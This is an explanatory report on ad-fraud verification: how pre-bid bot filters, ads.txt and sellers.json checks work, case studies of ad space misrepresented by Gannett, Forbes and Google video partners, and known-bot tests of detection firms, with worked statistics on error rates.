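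The Media Rating Council (2026) renewed its accreditation of DoubleVerify's and HUMAN's pre-bid products in April and added Integral Ad Science's in June. Its auditors test whether a verification firm's files and databases are accurate, available and built as the standard requires. They do not test whether a platform used the right fields or how it used the result, so the accreditations do not cover the decision to bid.

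When an ad reaches a known bot, the verification firm can therefore say truthfully that it flagged the bot, and the platform can say truthfully that it followed its settings. The advertiser may have paid for both services, and it would need records from both companies to work out where the warning failed to get through.

A platform may also ignore a label on purpose. Several of AdExchanger's sources thought that platforms kept serving ads to data-centre addresses because they feared blocking people who use VPNs, which replace a person's address with one belonging to a data centre. AdExchanger's bot specialist replied that this could not excuse ads served to crawlers that never share addresses with VPNs. For other data-centre traffic, whether the fear is reasonable depends on how many people a filter blocks along with the bots.

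### How many of the blocked visitors are people

Suppose a platform receives 1 billion requests a day, and bots send 2% of them. Its filter blocks 90% of bot requests and wrongly blocks 1% of human requests. It therefore blocks 18 million of the 20 million bot requests and 9.8 million of the 980 million human requests. About 35% of the 27.8 million blocked requests come from people.

The filter works well for advertisers. After filtering, bots account for only about 0.2% of the remaining requests, and advertisers have lost just 1% of the people they could have reached. Most of the harm falls on publishers. If every blocked request would have sold at $2 per thousand, then each day advertisers would avoid $36,000 of bot traffic, and publishers and their middlemen would lose $19,600 from ads that people would have seen.

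The result depends heavily on how common bots are. If *p* is the share of requests from bots, *d* the share of bots that the filter catches and *f* the share of people it wrongly flags, then the human share of what it blocks is *f*(1 − *p*) / [*f*(1 − *p*) + *dp*]. With the same filter and 1 billion requests:

| Requests from bots | Bot requests blocked | Human requests blocked | Human share of blocked requests |
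|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6% | 5.4 million | 9.9 million | 65% |
| 1.2% | 10.8 million | 9.9 million | 48% |
| 2% | 18 million | 9.8 million | 35% |
| 10% | 90 million | 9 million | 9% |
| 40% | 360 million | 6 million | 2% |

When bots make about 1.1% of requests, the filter blocks as many people as bots. The lower rows are realistic for some sites. In 2025 the publisher The Arena Group said it withheld ads from roughly 40% of the traffic to its site.

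The top two rows match recent figures from the verification firms. PPC Land reports that in 2026 Integral Ad Science measured invalid traffic at about 1.2% worldwide, and DoubleVerify reported 0.6% for fraud and sophisticated invalid traffic in North America. Both firms measure campaigns they help protect, so the share of invalid traffic in unfiltered requests is probably higher.

The low figures also limit how often the firms' detectors can be wrong. DoubleVerify's reported rate of 0.6% includes any people flagged by mistake, so its post-serve detector can wrongly flag no more than about 0.6% of human impressions, and perhaps far fewer. If the filter in the example wrongly flagged 0.1% of people instead of 1%, the human share of blocked requests would fall from 35% to 5%. But a pre-bid filter has less evidence to work with, so we can't assume it is as accurate as a post-serve detector.

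Because the share of bot traffic varies by site, a platform could also set its filter differently for each one. On a local newspaper's site where bots send 0.5% of requests, about two thirds of the requests the example filter blocks would come from humans, so the platform might require stronger evidence before blocking. On a site where bots send 40% of requests, it could block on weaker evidence.

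Mistakes are harder to find when a firm blocks before the bid. If a firm wrongly removes an impression afterwards, a person has seen the ad and the publisher has a record of it, and the Council requires firms to let publishers challenge the decision. If a buying platform wrongly declines to bid, the publisher sees one fewer bidder in the auction, which happens all day for ordinary reasons. The Council generally treats errors as material once they reach 5% of reported activity. The example filter's mistakes are below that, at about 1% of all requests, although the Council also expects firms to look for smaller errors.

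The verification firm has trouble seeing the mistakes too. HUMAN uses evidence from delivered ads to train MediaGuard and check its predictions, but a blocked request never produces a delivered ad. If a filter wrongly blocks an IP address shared by a whole apartment building, the blocked auctions produce no new evidence that could correct the error.

Filling a small random sample of flagged requests would help show how often the quick check blocks real people. If the platform in the example filled one in every thousand, it would buy 27,800 ads a day for about $56, at $2 per thousand. The firm's script could then examine each visitor thoroughly, and should find that around 9,800 of the ads had reached people. The bot operators would earn very little from the sample and learn little from it. The script also makes mistakes, especially with bots built to fool it, so the sample would show how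 often the two checks disagree but could miss the errors they share.

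## Checking who is selling the ad space and where the ad runs

Even a filter that recognised every bot would approve ad views by real people on a quiz site whose owner sells the space as a national newspaper's. In 2017 several newspapers looked for this kind of fraud by searching the auctions for ad space offered under their own names.

### Newspapers that knew the right answer

In September 2017 the Financial Times searched ad exchanges for space offered as its own. It sold banner ads through only two exchanges and no video ads by automated auction. It found 300 accounts offering banner space under its name on 10 exchanges and video space on 15, according to Digiday's *The FT warns advertisers after discovering high levels of domain spoofing*. In one day the exchanges offered as much fake FT video space as the real site produced in a month. The newspaper valued the fake space at £1 million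 a month.

The FT wrote to the exchanges, then tested them by buying space that claimed to be on FT.com. Digiday's *The Financial Times got 24 ad exchanges to stop spoofing its site* reports that the FT spent $500 over a few days at the end of October and found that 24 of the 25 exchanges had stopped selling such space. Most offers in these auctions go unsold, so a completed purchase is better evidence that an advertiser's money could reach a forger than an offer is. But the FT had also just adopted ads.txt, the public list of authorised sellers, and the purchases can't show whether the letters or the list had more effect.

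News UK, which publishes *The Sun* and *The Times*, ran a cleaner test that December. Between 3 and 5 a.m. it switched off all automated sales on its sites, so any offer of its space had to be false. Each hour there were 650,000 such offers, which drew 2.9 million bids, according to Digiday's *News UK finds high levels of domain spoofing*. News UK asked its six biggest selling platforms for their records. Two had carried no false offers, two had carried some, and two had not yet provided any records.

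These tests were strong because the newspapers knew the true answer in advance. A bot detector has to classify each visitor, and for most visitors nobody ever learns whether the classification was correct. News UK knew there were no genuine offers, so every offer it counted was fake, however well the forger had copied the site. The FT's video test worked the same way, but nobody had to switch anything off.

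The money estimates are much weaker than the counts. News UK estimated from two hours in the middle of the night that advertisers were wasting £700,000 a month. At 650,000 offers an hour, or about 468 million a month, that figure is right if every offer sold, at around £1.50 per thousand. Methbot earned a small fraction of what its offers suggested, and the same could be true here. It could also be true of a larger study by 16 publishers, including *The New York Times* and *The Washington Post*, which Digiday covered that month. They estimated that $3.5 million a day was spent on fake video space. Their comparison of what they had sold with what buying platforms were offered is more solid. In the worst case, only one in 400 video impressions listed under a publisher's name was genuine.

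A newspaper can only run this test on ad space sold under its own name, though. An advertiser buying from 10,000 websites can't ask each of them to stop selling for two hours.

### How a buyer looks up a seller

IAB Tech Lab introduced ads.txt ("authorized digital sellers") in May 2017 so that buyers could check a seller automatically. One reason given in IAB's *Trustworthy Supply Chain* (2017), a set of slides promoting the file, was that well-known websites had more ad space on offer than anyone could explain.

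Each line of the file authorises one account. It gives the exchange's domain, the account number there, and the word DIRECT if the publisher controls the account itself or RESELLER if it has authorised another company to sell. Anyone can read the file by adding "/ads.txt" to the site's address.

Two later records cover the rest of the chain. In a sellers.json file, an exchange or selling platform lists the accounts it pays, with each holder's name and website unless the holder is confidential. It also labels each holder as a publisher, an intermediary or both. The supply-chain record is part of the bid request and lists, in order, the accounts the ad space has passed through.

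Suppose a newspaper, Harbour News, sells space through a small company called Midsell, which resells it on a large exchange called Bigex. The buying platform would have these records:

| Record | Who writes it | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| Site field of the bid request | The sellers | harbournews.example |
| Supply-chain record in the bid request | The sellers | Account 778 at Midsell, then account 4410 at Bigex |
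| Harbour News's ads.txt | The newspaper | midsell.example, 778, DIRECT; bigex.example, 4410, RESELLER |
| Midsell's sellers.json | Midsell | 778 is Harbour News, a publisher |
| Bigex's sellers.json | Bigex | 4410 is Midsell, an intermediary |

*The Inventory is Dark and Full of Misinformation* (Vekaria, Nithyanand and Shafiq, 2022) describes how the platform should work backwards through the chain. The platform first looks up account 4410 in Bigex's file and finds Midsell, which matches the previous link. It then looks up 778 in Midsell's file and finds Harbour News. Finally, it opens the newspaper's ads.txt and finds both accounts there. Everything agrees, so the platform can bid. It can collect the files beforehand, so the lookup needn't take up much of the time before the auction's deadline.

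Suppose the owner of the quiz site has account 9032 at Bigex and sends out a bid request in Harbour News's name. The newspaper's ads.txt doesn't list 9032, so the platform declines. If he copies the newspaper's account number instead, the request passes, but the exchange pays Harbour News, which holds that account. To pass the check and collect the money, he needs help from someone who holds a listed account.

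The lookup works because the newspaper writes one of the records, and the quiz site's owner can't change it. It also depends on the exchange giving the true account number and on the buyer doing the lookup. Jason Tollestrup of *The Washington Post* told Digiday in 2017 that ads.txt would not stop anyone from offering counterfeit space, but could stop buyers from buying it. Google helped by adding ads.txt filters to its ad products, which pressured the rest of the trade to do the same.

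### Missing files and wrong entries

The file spread quickly at first. Olejnik's early study, *Enhancing user transparency in online ads ecosystem with site self-disclosures*, measured a 178-fold rise, to 18.1% of the 100,000 most popular websites. Vekaria and colleagues found that by February 2022 about 20,000 of the top 100,000 had one, which is hardly more. Many of the others presumably don't sell ad space by auction and so don't need one. The file is rarer among less popular sites. For *The Devil is in the Details*, Papadogiannakis, Papadopoulos and colleagues (2023) tried to retrieve it from almost 7 million websites and got 456,971 files.

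Many ads.txt files also contain mistakes. Bashir, Arshad and colleagues (2019) tracked the files over time in *A Longitudinal Analysis of the ads.txt Standard* and found so many syntax errors and inconsistencies that software had trouble processing them. Three years later, Vekaria and colleagues compared 251 misinformation websites with 251 other sites of similar popularity. They found that 83% of the misinformation sites and 65% of the others listed account numbers that did not appear in the exchange's own file.

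The second percentage is the bigger problem for a buyer. Mismatches are somewhat more common on bad sites, but a platform that refused to bid whenever it found one would also turn away most good sites. The platform therefore has a commercial reason to ignore mismatches, so forgers can go unnoticed among sites that are only careless.

Exchanges make mistakes too. Papadogiannakis and colleagues found more than 26,000 accounts, at 421 ad networks, that the publisher's file and the network's file described differently, for instance as a publisher's own account in one and an intermediary's in the other. In one network's file, several people unconnected to Facebook had registered facebook.com as their own website, under names such as "malik" and "Barcelona". The network evidently did not check those entries carefully. The team also found 28 websites, including online shops and model agencies, that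 had copied Google's sellers.json and published it as their own.

Engineers still build on these three records. *A Network Routing Approach to Supply Path Optimization in Programmatic Advertising* (2026) uses them as a map of the market that software can use to choose a route between publisher and advertiser. The paper calls the result a "verifiable blueprint", but with this many wrong entries, a buyer could verify only some of the routes.

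### Unrelated sites that share an account

A company with several websites often uses one seller account for all of them. This practice, called pooling, is legitimate and saves work. When sites with different owners share an account, the practice is called "dark pooling", and the quiz site's owner can use it to get the help he needs.

The quiz site's owner might agree to give Harbour News a share of the revenue in return for using its Midsell account, 778. He lists the account in his own ads.txt, and his bid requests pass the lookup even though Midsell never vetted his site. He can also put the newspaper's name in the requests, and they still pass because the newspaper's file lists the same account. A buyer might notice that Midsell registered 778 to Harbour News and not to a quiz site. But the buyer would see the same mismatch for a legitimate second newspaper owned by the same company,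 and it has no public list of which sites belong together.

Website owners often list an account as DIRECT without having a direct deal with the ad network that issued it. This happens when an intermediary gives all its clients its own account number and has them label it DIRECT. Papadogiannakis and colleagues found one such number on 42,412 websites. It belonged to the ad company 33Across, which the issuing network openly described as an intermediary.

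Vekaria and colleagues found 79,000 account numbers listed by more than one of the top sites, and 8,700 of these also appeared on at least one of the 669 misinformation sites they studied. Papadogiannakis and colleagues looked at far more websites, but only at accounts marked DIRECT, and found almost 15,000 shared by sites with different registered owners. The real number is probably higher, because most registrations hide the owner's name and they could identify the owners of only 3,981 websites.

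A shared account number in ads.txt files does not prove that money changed hands, since anyone can copy a line from a respectable site's file. Vekaria and colleagues therefore loaded each misinformation site twice in an automated browser and searched the ad traffic for account numbers belonging to others. They confirmed 297 shared accounts across 38 exchanges. This is an undercount because a browser mostly receives traffic from auction winners, and the winners change with each visit.

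They also found ads from 55 well-known brands on these sites and wrote to all of them. Eleven replied, and eight said they had not known. Four confirmed that they used a service meant to keep their ads off such pages. One of them found no sign of the site in its buying platform's logs or in Integral Ad Science's warnings, and suspected dark pooling. More than half of the misinformation sites that shared an account with unrelated sites had ads from well-known brands, compared with less than a third of the other misinformation sites. Sharing an account may have caused the difference, but sites that put more effort into selling their space may also be better at attracting brands in other ways.

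Telling the right company about a shared account seems to help. For *Towards Multi-Stakeholder Vulnerability Notifications in the Ad-Tech Supply Chain*, Vekaria, Nithyanand and Shafiq (2024) sent warnings to 2,900 publishers, ad networks and advertisers during a nine-month study. Of the ad networks they warned, 81.6% dealt with shared accounts on their own systems, while publishers were the least responsive. The FT had a similar experience when it wrote to the exchanges. A network can close an account, and a publisher may not know that its intermediary is lending one out. Networks also earn a share of every sale, which may be why so many of them did not act until an outsider wrote to them.

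### Gannett

A bid request can name the wrong page even when the seller's account is genuine, properly listed and used by its rightful owner. This happened at Gannett, the publisher of *USA Today* and several hundred local papers, from May 2021 to March 2022.

Gannett used header bidding, in which code on the page asks several exchanges for bids before the page contacts the publisher's own ad server. The reader's browser sends these requests, so anyone can read them in the browser's developer tools. MediaPost's *Gannett Spoofed Advertisers For 9 Months, Researchers Say* reports that in September 2021 Braedon Vickers, an independent researcher, noticed that some requests named a different page from the one on his screen.

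Adalytics' *Marketers & ad tech companies should regularly audit log files* gives many examples of requests that misstated where an ad would run. On one *USA Today* article about a man who had raided the US Capitol, the requests listed the website of a Wisconsin farming newspaper and a 2016 article about restaurants. The subject keywords, and the ratings advertisers use to avoid upsetting news, also came from the restaurant article. Adalytics examined more than 1,600 recorded page views. The request never contained the right page address, and in 86% of the views it listed the wrong website.

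Buyers' seller checks did not catch the mismatch, because Gannett owned both the site where the ads ran and the site named to buyers, and sold space on both through the same accounts. Vickers called this "authorized spoofing", according to Marketing Dive, though he did not claim Gannett did it on purpose.

The verification firms had better evidence than the bidders. Integral Ad Science's code ran on every Gannett page and also inside some of the ads. In one case it ran inside a bank's ad on *USA Today*, but the data the ad passed to it listed *The Detroit News* as the site the bank had bid on. Code from HUMAN, Pixalate and Oracle's Moat also received both the actual address and the one given to bidders, which a program could have compared instantly. Adalytics couldn't tell whether any of the firms had noticed and warned somebody privately, but the ads kept running for nine months.

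Some exchanges avoided the problem because of how they had built their software. Every request to Amazon and OpenX contained the correct page. Requests to Yahoo and Xandr had no field for the page, possibly because those companies didn't let publishers fill it in. PubMatic and Index Exchange accepted the page Gannett reported and passed it on to buyers.

Gannett admitted the mistake. Editor & Publisher's *Gannett cites human error as cause of ad-exchange misrepresentations* reports that the company blamed human error in a change to how it sent data to the exchanges, and put the revenue involved at under $10 million. Gannett said the change left the system reusing stored values from other pages. The revenue figure is compatible with reports that billions of ads were affected, since $10 million buys 2 billion ads at $5 per thousand. Krzysztof Franaszek, the founder of Adalytics, also thought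 it was an accident. He had looked for a way Gannett could profit and found none, and in some cases the system had replaced a harmless story about school football with one about the war in Syria.

Gannett also said that its auctions still contained some accurate information, such as page addresses, from which advertisers and their suppliers could have worked out the real site. This only partly excuses Gannett, but it makes everyone else's failure to notice look worse. AdMonsters' *Gannett's Flub; Pubs Caught in the Middle of Russia-Ukraine Conflict* (2022) asked why neither the fraud detection companies nor the ads.txt file had caught the problem. Ads.txt missed it because the file lists who may sell a site's space, not which page a reader has open.

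### Forbes and the "www3" pages

Two years later the business magazine *Forbes* had a similar problem, and there was more reason for suspicion. Besides its normal site at www.forbes.com, it ran pages at www3.forbes.com that turned old articles into slideshows. Adalytics' *Does Forbes operate “made for advertising” pages and transact mis-declared ad inventory?* reported in 2024 that one visitor received more than 200 ads while clicking through a 52-slide list of rich people, compared with three to ten for an article on the normal site. Most of the slideshows' readers came from paid links on other websites. Forbes told search engines not to list the pages, and anyone who typed in the www3 address landed on the normal site.

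Some advertisers had blocked www3.forbes.com, but their ads ran there anyway. Media.net, an ad technology company, ran the server that passed Forbes's ad space to the selling platforms. Adalytics found that the server's requests to four of them, Magnite, PubMatic, TripleLift and Xandr, gave the page's address as www.forbes.com, so the block never applied. The same server sent the full www3 address to another platform, Sharethrough.

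An engineer who knew the software told Adalytics that making it send different information to different bidders takes substantial effort. AdExchanger's *Why Does Ad Tech Still Fail To Spot* reports that Forbes and Media.net denied any intent. Media.net blamed a coding error, which it declined to explain, and pointed out that it earned a flat fee and gained nothing from false addresses. The wrong addresses disappeared on 22 March 2024, two days after Forbes first contacted Adalytics, and Forbes shut the www3 pages soon afterwards. So somebody knew fairly quickly where to look, but that would be true whether the false addresses came from a mistake or a deliberate setting.

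Forbes and Media.net both put the mislabelled space at about 1% of the impressions on www3, which had about 1% of Forbes's audience. One media buyer told AdExchanger that the discrepancy affected about 20% of what their agency had bought from Forbes that year. Both figures could be right, because an agency that bought mostly through the four affected platforms would receive far more than its share of the mislabelled space. An auditor who looked only at the low average might not have investigated further.

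George Ivie, who runs the Media Rating Council, said the mismatch counted as sophisticated invalid traffic and the firms the Council accredits should have caught it. Rocky Moss of DeepSee, a company that rates websites, plausibly explained that a verification firm can easily miss the switch if it treats every page under forbes.com as interchangeable. His own firm had listed www3 separately since March 2023 and gave its list to a client to use for blocking. Adalytics, which was working with the same client, noticed that the client had still bought space sold as "www.forbes.com" where the ad's measurement code recorded www3.

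### YouTube ads on other people's sites

The third dispute, over the ad space, is the hardest to settle. Google sells YouTube video ads called TrueView, which viewers can skip after five seconds. Its rules required the ads to play with sound and not to start just because someone scrolled down the page. Some of the ads ran on other websites and apps, which Google calls its video partners. Adalytics' *Did Google mislead advertisers about TrueView skippable in-stream ads* reported in June 2023 that many partners played them silently, in small boxes at the edge of the page or with no other video around them. In some campaigns, between 42% and 75% of the money had gone to partner sites and apps that fell short of Google's standards.

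Google rejected this, and Renaud (2023), a Google director, called the sampling unreliable in *Transparency and brand safety on Google Video Partners*. He wrote that most campaigns ran overwhelmingly on YouTube, that advertisers could opt out of the partner sites, and that Google does not charge for every ad it serves. He also cited outside firms. Pixability found 11% of its clients' ads on partner sites, Integral Ad Science found 21%, and DoubleVerify measured 93% of the ad space on partner sites as viewable and 78% as audible.

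Adalytics reported on particular campaigns whose owners had shared their records, while Google's sources averaged over many advertisers. In *Summarising the Adalytics report on Google Video Partner Skippable in-stream ad inventory* (2023), ISBA, the British advertisers' trade body, interprets Integral Ad Science's statement to mean that fewer than 10% of advertisers had shares as high as those in the report. An average of 21% is consistent with a few campaigns at 75%.

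Google was right that Adalytics had not shown how common the problem was. Still, Google's own figures imply that 22% of partner space was silent. Some of that was probably legitimate, since Google also placed other kinds of video ad on partner sites, but nobody published a breakdown. Adalytics also disputed Google's claim that advertisers could opt out, quoting Google's help pages to show that those running one type of sales campaign could not.

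The outside firms' figures are also less independent than they look. Adalytics reported that YouTube had not let outside firms place their own measurement code on its ads since 2016. Adalytics' *Responses to inquiries with the Media Rating Council* reproduces an email in which a Council official wrote that some firms had begun to receive data about the partner sites, but that the Council did not consider this direct independent measurement. The Council audited Google's own counting of these ads, but only for ads inside a video player and only in one of Google's reports.

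According to MediaPost's *Google, YouTube Wizardry Should Make Marketers 'Look Behind The Curtain'*, Google gave a few advertisers goodwill credits of less than $1,000 each and presented the small amounts as support for its view that the report was wrong. Google chose the amounts, so they are weak evidence either way.

### Loading the page and comparing

In all three cases an outsider loaded the pages and compared what was there with what the seller had claimed. For a web page, an auditor can do this with an ordinary browser that records its network traffic. The auditor opens the page and compares its real address with the address in the requests sent to the exchanges. If the two differ, the ad's code will often contain the address that the buyer received, which shows whether the false address reached the buyer.

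How much this catches depends on what the auditor counts as a match:

| Check | Quiz site posing as a newspaper | Gannett | Forbes www3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the seller's account in the site's ads.txt? | Caught, unless someone shares an account | Missed | Missed |
| Is the domain the same? | Caught | Caught in 86% of page views | Missed |
| Is the domain the same, including "www" or "www3"? | Caught | Caught in 86% of page views | Caught |
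| Is the full page address the same? | Caught | Caught in every page view | Caught |

A program that required the full address to match would flag the many honest sellers who send only the domain. A sensible rule would treat a missing address as unknown and a contradictory one as an error. None of these checks would have helped with the YouTube partner sites, where the dispute was about the video player, so someone would have had to watch the page and listen.

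Auditors also have to reach a site the way real readers do. Adalytics checked www3.forbes.com by following the paid links. Anyone who typed in the address instead would have found the normal site and might have concluded that nothing was wrong.

A few page loads can prove that something happened but not how often. To estimate how often, an advertiser could load a random sample of pages from its own records. If 120 of 400 randomly chosen partner placements turned out to be silent, the true share would probably be between 25% and 35%, regardless of the advertiser's opinion of Google. Adalytics had placement reports from advertisers who volunteered them, so its sample can't give a figure for the whole network.

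Outsiders can use this method only where they can see the requests. Vickers could read Gannett's requests because his own browser sent them. Forbes's requests went from one company's server to another's, and Adalytics saw them only because the software had a debugging mode that sent a copy back to the browser. If Media.net had switched that mode off, an outsider would have had only whatever traces remained in the ads.

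Apps on televisions are even harder to check, because there is no web page for an outsider to open. HUMAN's researchers describe an operation they call NewsJunkie, in which a group of related sellers sent synthetic bid requests under the names of local news apps and well-known TV apps. They say it exploited the limited signals available for measuring ads on televisions. HUMAN could find the operation because it checks bid requests for a large part of the market. A single advertiser would see only its own purchases, under the app names the sellers had chosen.

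## Testing the detectors with traffic known to be bots

An auditor can check a page's address against the one the seller gave, but cannot look up whether a person or a bot opened the page. To measure how often a verification firm gets that wrong, a tester has to send it visitors already known to be people or bots, much as News UK knew that every offer of its space was false.

### What a firm's own figures leave out

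Suppose a firm reports that 1.2% of a campaign's impressions were invalid. As in the earlier filter example, *p* is the share of traffic that comes from bots, *d* is the share of bots the detector catches and *f* is the share of people it wrongly flags. The reported rate *r* is then

*r* = *dp* + *f*(1 − *p*)

The advertiser knows *r* and none of the other three. Very different combinations produce the same 1.2%:

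| Bots caught (*d*) | People wrongly flagged (*f*) | True share of bots (*p*) |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0% | 1.3% |
| 90% | 1% | 0.2% |
| 17% | 0% | 7.1% |
| 17% | 0.5% | 4.2% |

The reported rate can also fall because fraudsters have found a way past the detector, which lowers *d*. The campaign then looks cleaner than it did the month before.

A known-case test avoids this problem by fixing *p*. If every visitor is a bot, *p* is 1 and the reported rate is *d*. If every visitor is a person, *p* is 0 and the reported rate is *f*. The best-known tests of ad verification firms have used only bots.

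### Dhar's website

In 2016 the fraud researcher Shailin Dhar bought a website that no exchange had flagged, filled it with stolen articles, and added ad tags and the tracking code of several verification firms. He then bought a large amount of botnet traffic from a disreputable seller and sent it to the site. *On pre-bid bot detection and filtration*, a March 2025 report by Adalytics, recounts that Integral Ad Science's filter classified 83% of the traffic as human. When Dhar told the seller that the firm had caught 17%, the seller replied that the firm had been lucky and usually caught about 5%. The trade site AdMonsters reported that one well-known firm in the test had caught only 14% and that others had done slightly better.

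Nobody had any other reason to visit Dhar's site, so he could be fairly sure that he had paid for the visits, but he had to trust the seller that they came from bots. Some sellers deliver real people by opening the site in a window behind the page those people are reading. If Dhar's seller mixed in a few of these visits, some of the "human" verdicts were correct. The test also covered only one seller's bots at one time, and the detection firms have had years to improve since.

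The seller's answer is revealing, because it suggests that he had been measuring the filter himself.

### Cheats run the same test

Sellers of bot traffic know what they are sending, so they can test detectors with it as easily as researchers can. In Digiday's *How traffic resellers trip third-party verification filters*, ad fraud consultant Augustine Fou says that resellers regularly get accounts with verification firms or use an acquaintance's. They then change their bots' behaviour and watch the dashboard until the firm stops flagging the bots. The behaviour that works might be an exact combination of mouse movements and clicks, which the reseller then uses in all the traffic it sells.

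Brokers told Dhar that they had access to filters from DoubleVerify and Integral Ad Science, but not to Moat's. They combined the tricks that had beaten the first two filters to improve their chances against Moat's. DoubleVerify's chief operating officer at the time told Digiday that the company vetted its customers, but that criminals were always finding ways to exploit its tools. A director at Forensiq, another detection company, pointed out that fraud researchers also benefit when fraud looks like the biggest problem.

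A dashboard can reveal a detector's method, just as a refusal to bid can. Reporting only one total per campaign doesn't help much if a reseller sends a different kind of bot to each of ten websites and compares the ten totals.

The bots on sale are therefore the ones that survived this tuning, so Dhar tested the filter on bots that were harder to detect than the average crawler. They were also the kind a dishonest site owner would buy.

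### Three crawlers and two million websites

Adalytics used bots whose operators had no interest in ad money, so it didn't have to trust a seller. It obtained the records of three crawlers, covering more than two million websites and more than seven years. These crawlers open each page in a browser and save what the page loads, including ads and verification firms' code. Adalytics could search these records for ads without sending any traffic.

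| Crawler | What it is for | How it appears to a website |
|---|---|---|
| HTTP Archive | Studying how websites are built; it loads millions of pages a month | Announces itself in the user agent and runs from Google's data centres |
| URLScan | Checking suspicious pages that users submit | Usually as an ordinary Chrome browser, from data centres and sometimes household connections |
| An unnamed company's crawler | Various harmless purposes; it visits about seven million sites a month | As an ordinary browser, mostly from data centres |

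HTTP Archive's crawler is about as easy to detect as a bot can be. Its user agent contains a label that has been on IAB Tech Lab's bot list, the industry standard, since 2013.

The records show how often a firm was wrong only if its verdict reached the browser. Integral Ad Science sells publishers a tool that checks a visitor before the ads load and returns "true" or "false" for invalid traffic, and the crawlers saved these answers. In records from 2019 to 2024 across more than 1,200 websites, the tool labelled URLScan's crawler human 77% of the time. In records from 2022 to 2024, it labelled HTTP Archive's crawler human 17% of the time according to Adalytics's summary, or 16% according to its detailed results.

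The lower figure is more embarrassing, because a lookup in a public list should always catch a bot that identifies itself. Laura Edelson, a computer scientist at Northeastern University who reviewed the findings, compared the task to telling a person from a sock puppet holding a sign that says it is a sock puppet, according to PPC Land's *Bot traffic costing advertisers billions as fraud detection fails, investigation reveals*.

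The mistakes came in clusters. HTTP Archive's crawler visited *The Washington Post* every month from January 2022 to August 2024, and the tool labelled it human in 22 of those 32 months. The tool also gave conflicting answers during single visits. While URLScan's crawler was loading a page of the Swiss news site 20minuti.ch in March 2022, the tool ran 57 times, labelling the crawler a bot 40 times and human 17 times. On a page of *The Guardian*, it was wrong 10 times out of 15.

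A former employee of Integral Ad Science offered a possible reason in *Adalytics*, an AdExchanger article about the study. This person had seen the firm run its detection code on only half of impressions. If the tool answered "human" whenever the code did not run, that could explain the mixed answers on a single page. Skipping half the checks would produce at least 50% "human" answers, so it could explain much of the 77%. The rest would require the code to miss about 54% of the visits it did check. Skipped checks can't explain the 16%, unless the firm looked up declared bots every time and skipped only the harder checks.

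A bot specialist quoted in AdExchanger's *Verification providers missed easy to spot bots, says Adalytics* argued that a firm can be forgiven for misjudging a bot on the first day but should then catch every visit with the same fingerprint.

### A correct label and an ad anyway

Adalytics checked both whether tools recognised bots and whether the bots were still shown ads. On 23 April 2023, Integral Ad Science's tool correctly labelled URLScan's crawler a bot on Tripadvisor's Singapore site, but the page still showed the crawler an ad for Air New Zealand. The ad's code referred to a charge for Integral Ad Science's bot filter, which suggested that the airline was paying to avoid such visits.

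Several people told AdExchanger that the filters advertisers buy seemed to rate each website by its past share of bots, without checking each visitor in real time. If they are right, a bot on a reputable newspaper's site would get ads every time, however obvious it was. The sources were inferring this from the study and had not seen the filters' code. DoubleVerify describes its filter differently, saying that it looks up addresses and device identifiers.

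Some sites served no ads to HTTP Archive's crawler in years of visits. To find out why, Adalytics opened pages in an ordinary Chrome browser whose user agent it had changed to match the crawler's. Reuters, *The Wall Street Journal* and several sites managed by The Arena Group blocked the browser. Bloomberg made it solve a puzzle first. *The Washington Post*, *The New York Times*, *USA Today* and weather.com showed it ads. Since only the user agent had changed, the test shows that a publisher could recognise this bot and withhold ads from it with a very simple check of the user agent.

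The Arena Group told Adalytics that showing ads to bots might bring in money in the short term, but would fill its data with noise and lose it advertisers' trust. It also said it did not rely on a single detection company.

The check works only on bots that identify themselves. DoubleVerify (2025) found that one of the publishers praised for blocking HTTP Archive's crawler still served ads to URLScan's crawler. It did not name the publisher. Publishers are better placed than bidders to run the check, because every browser that requests a page sends the publisher a user agent directly, while the bid request may leave it out.

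### What the firms replied

DoubleVerify looked up all 115 examples that Adalytics published. In 62 of them it found none of its own code, so it had never examined the visit. Ten more involved impressions too old for its records. In the other 43, it said it had classified the impression as invalid after the ad ran and left it out of the billable count. It also said that many of the ads belonged to test campaigns, or ran where the advertiser or the buying platform was not using its filter.

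DoubleVerify also disputed the evidence that advertisers had paid for the filter. Adalytics had relied on text in the ads that mentioned a charge for "DoubleVerifyBotAvoidance". DoubleVerify said that the text came from the buying platform and that in at least one case the advertiser had not switched the filter on.

More than 90% of the examples came from URLScan, whose chief executive told DoubleVerify that its scanner does not announce itself, since this would defeat its purpose. This is DoubleVerify's best point, because Adalytics had called its study the largest analysis of declared bot traffic in digital advertising. AdExchanger had to correct its article on this point. Missing URLScan is therefore a more forgivable error than much of the press coverage implied. The objection doesn't affect the 16% figure, which comes from HTTP Archive's crawler alone. Adalytics had also explained in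 its description of the method that URLScan often poses as a normal browser.

Detecting a bot after the ad has run settles whether the advertiser should pay for the ad, but not whether a paid filter that should have blocked the ad worked. A buyer complained to AdExchanger that DoubleVerify's defence assumed that every client used both the filter and the later detection.

The Media Rating Council replied that the publisher tools from Integral Ad Science and DoubleVerify were not accredited, and that Integral Ad Science's pre-bid filter was not accredited at the time either. The 16% and 77% therefore come from a product that the Council's auditors had never examined. The former employee's account and the Council's statement that no service it accredits uses sampling could also both be true. As for ads that reached bots despite a warning, the Council said that platforms decide whether to serve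 an ad.

The Council had not tested the examples individually. It thought the firms probably had records of how they classified each impression, and encouraged them to share those records with clients and perhaps the public. It planned to add some of Adalytics' observations to its own tests. It also wrote that a "material amount" of sophisticated invalid traffic very likely goes undetected.

Adalytics did not estimate how many ads had gone to bots in total. It said that nobody should assume a company was at fault because it had handled one of the ads, since another company might have ignored a correct warning. It also acknowledged that code in an ad can mislead about who paid for it. The third crawler is unnamed, which is a real weakness because other researchers can't check results from records they can't identify. Adalytics also wrote that some advertisers' records and invoices suggested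 they had been billed for ads served to declared bots, but it did not publish those invoices.

### What a clean result proves

DoubleVerify's 43 catches out of 43 sound like a perfect score, but a detector with a fair number of misses can also have a good run. If a detector misses a share *m* of some kind of bot, the chance that it catches *n* of them in a row is

(1 − *m*)ⁿ

For a detector that misses 1%, the chance of catching 300 in a row is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9%. A worse detector would have an even smaller chance. So a tester who sends 300 bots and finds no misses can say with 95% confidence that the miss rate is below about 1%. A quick way to get the limit is to divide three by the number of cases:

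| Bots sent, all caught | Miss rate is below, with 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 43 | 6.7% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

A single miss among 300 raises the limit to about 1.6%.

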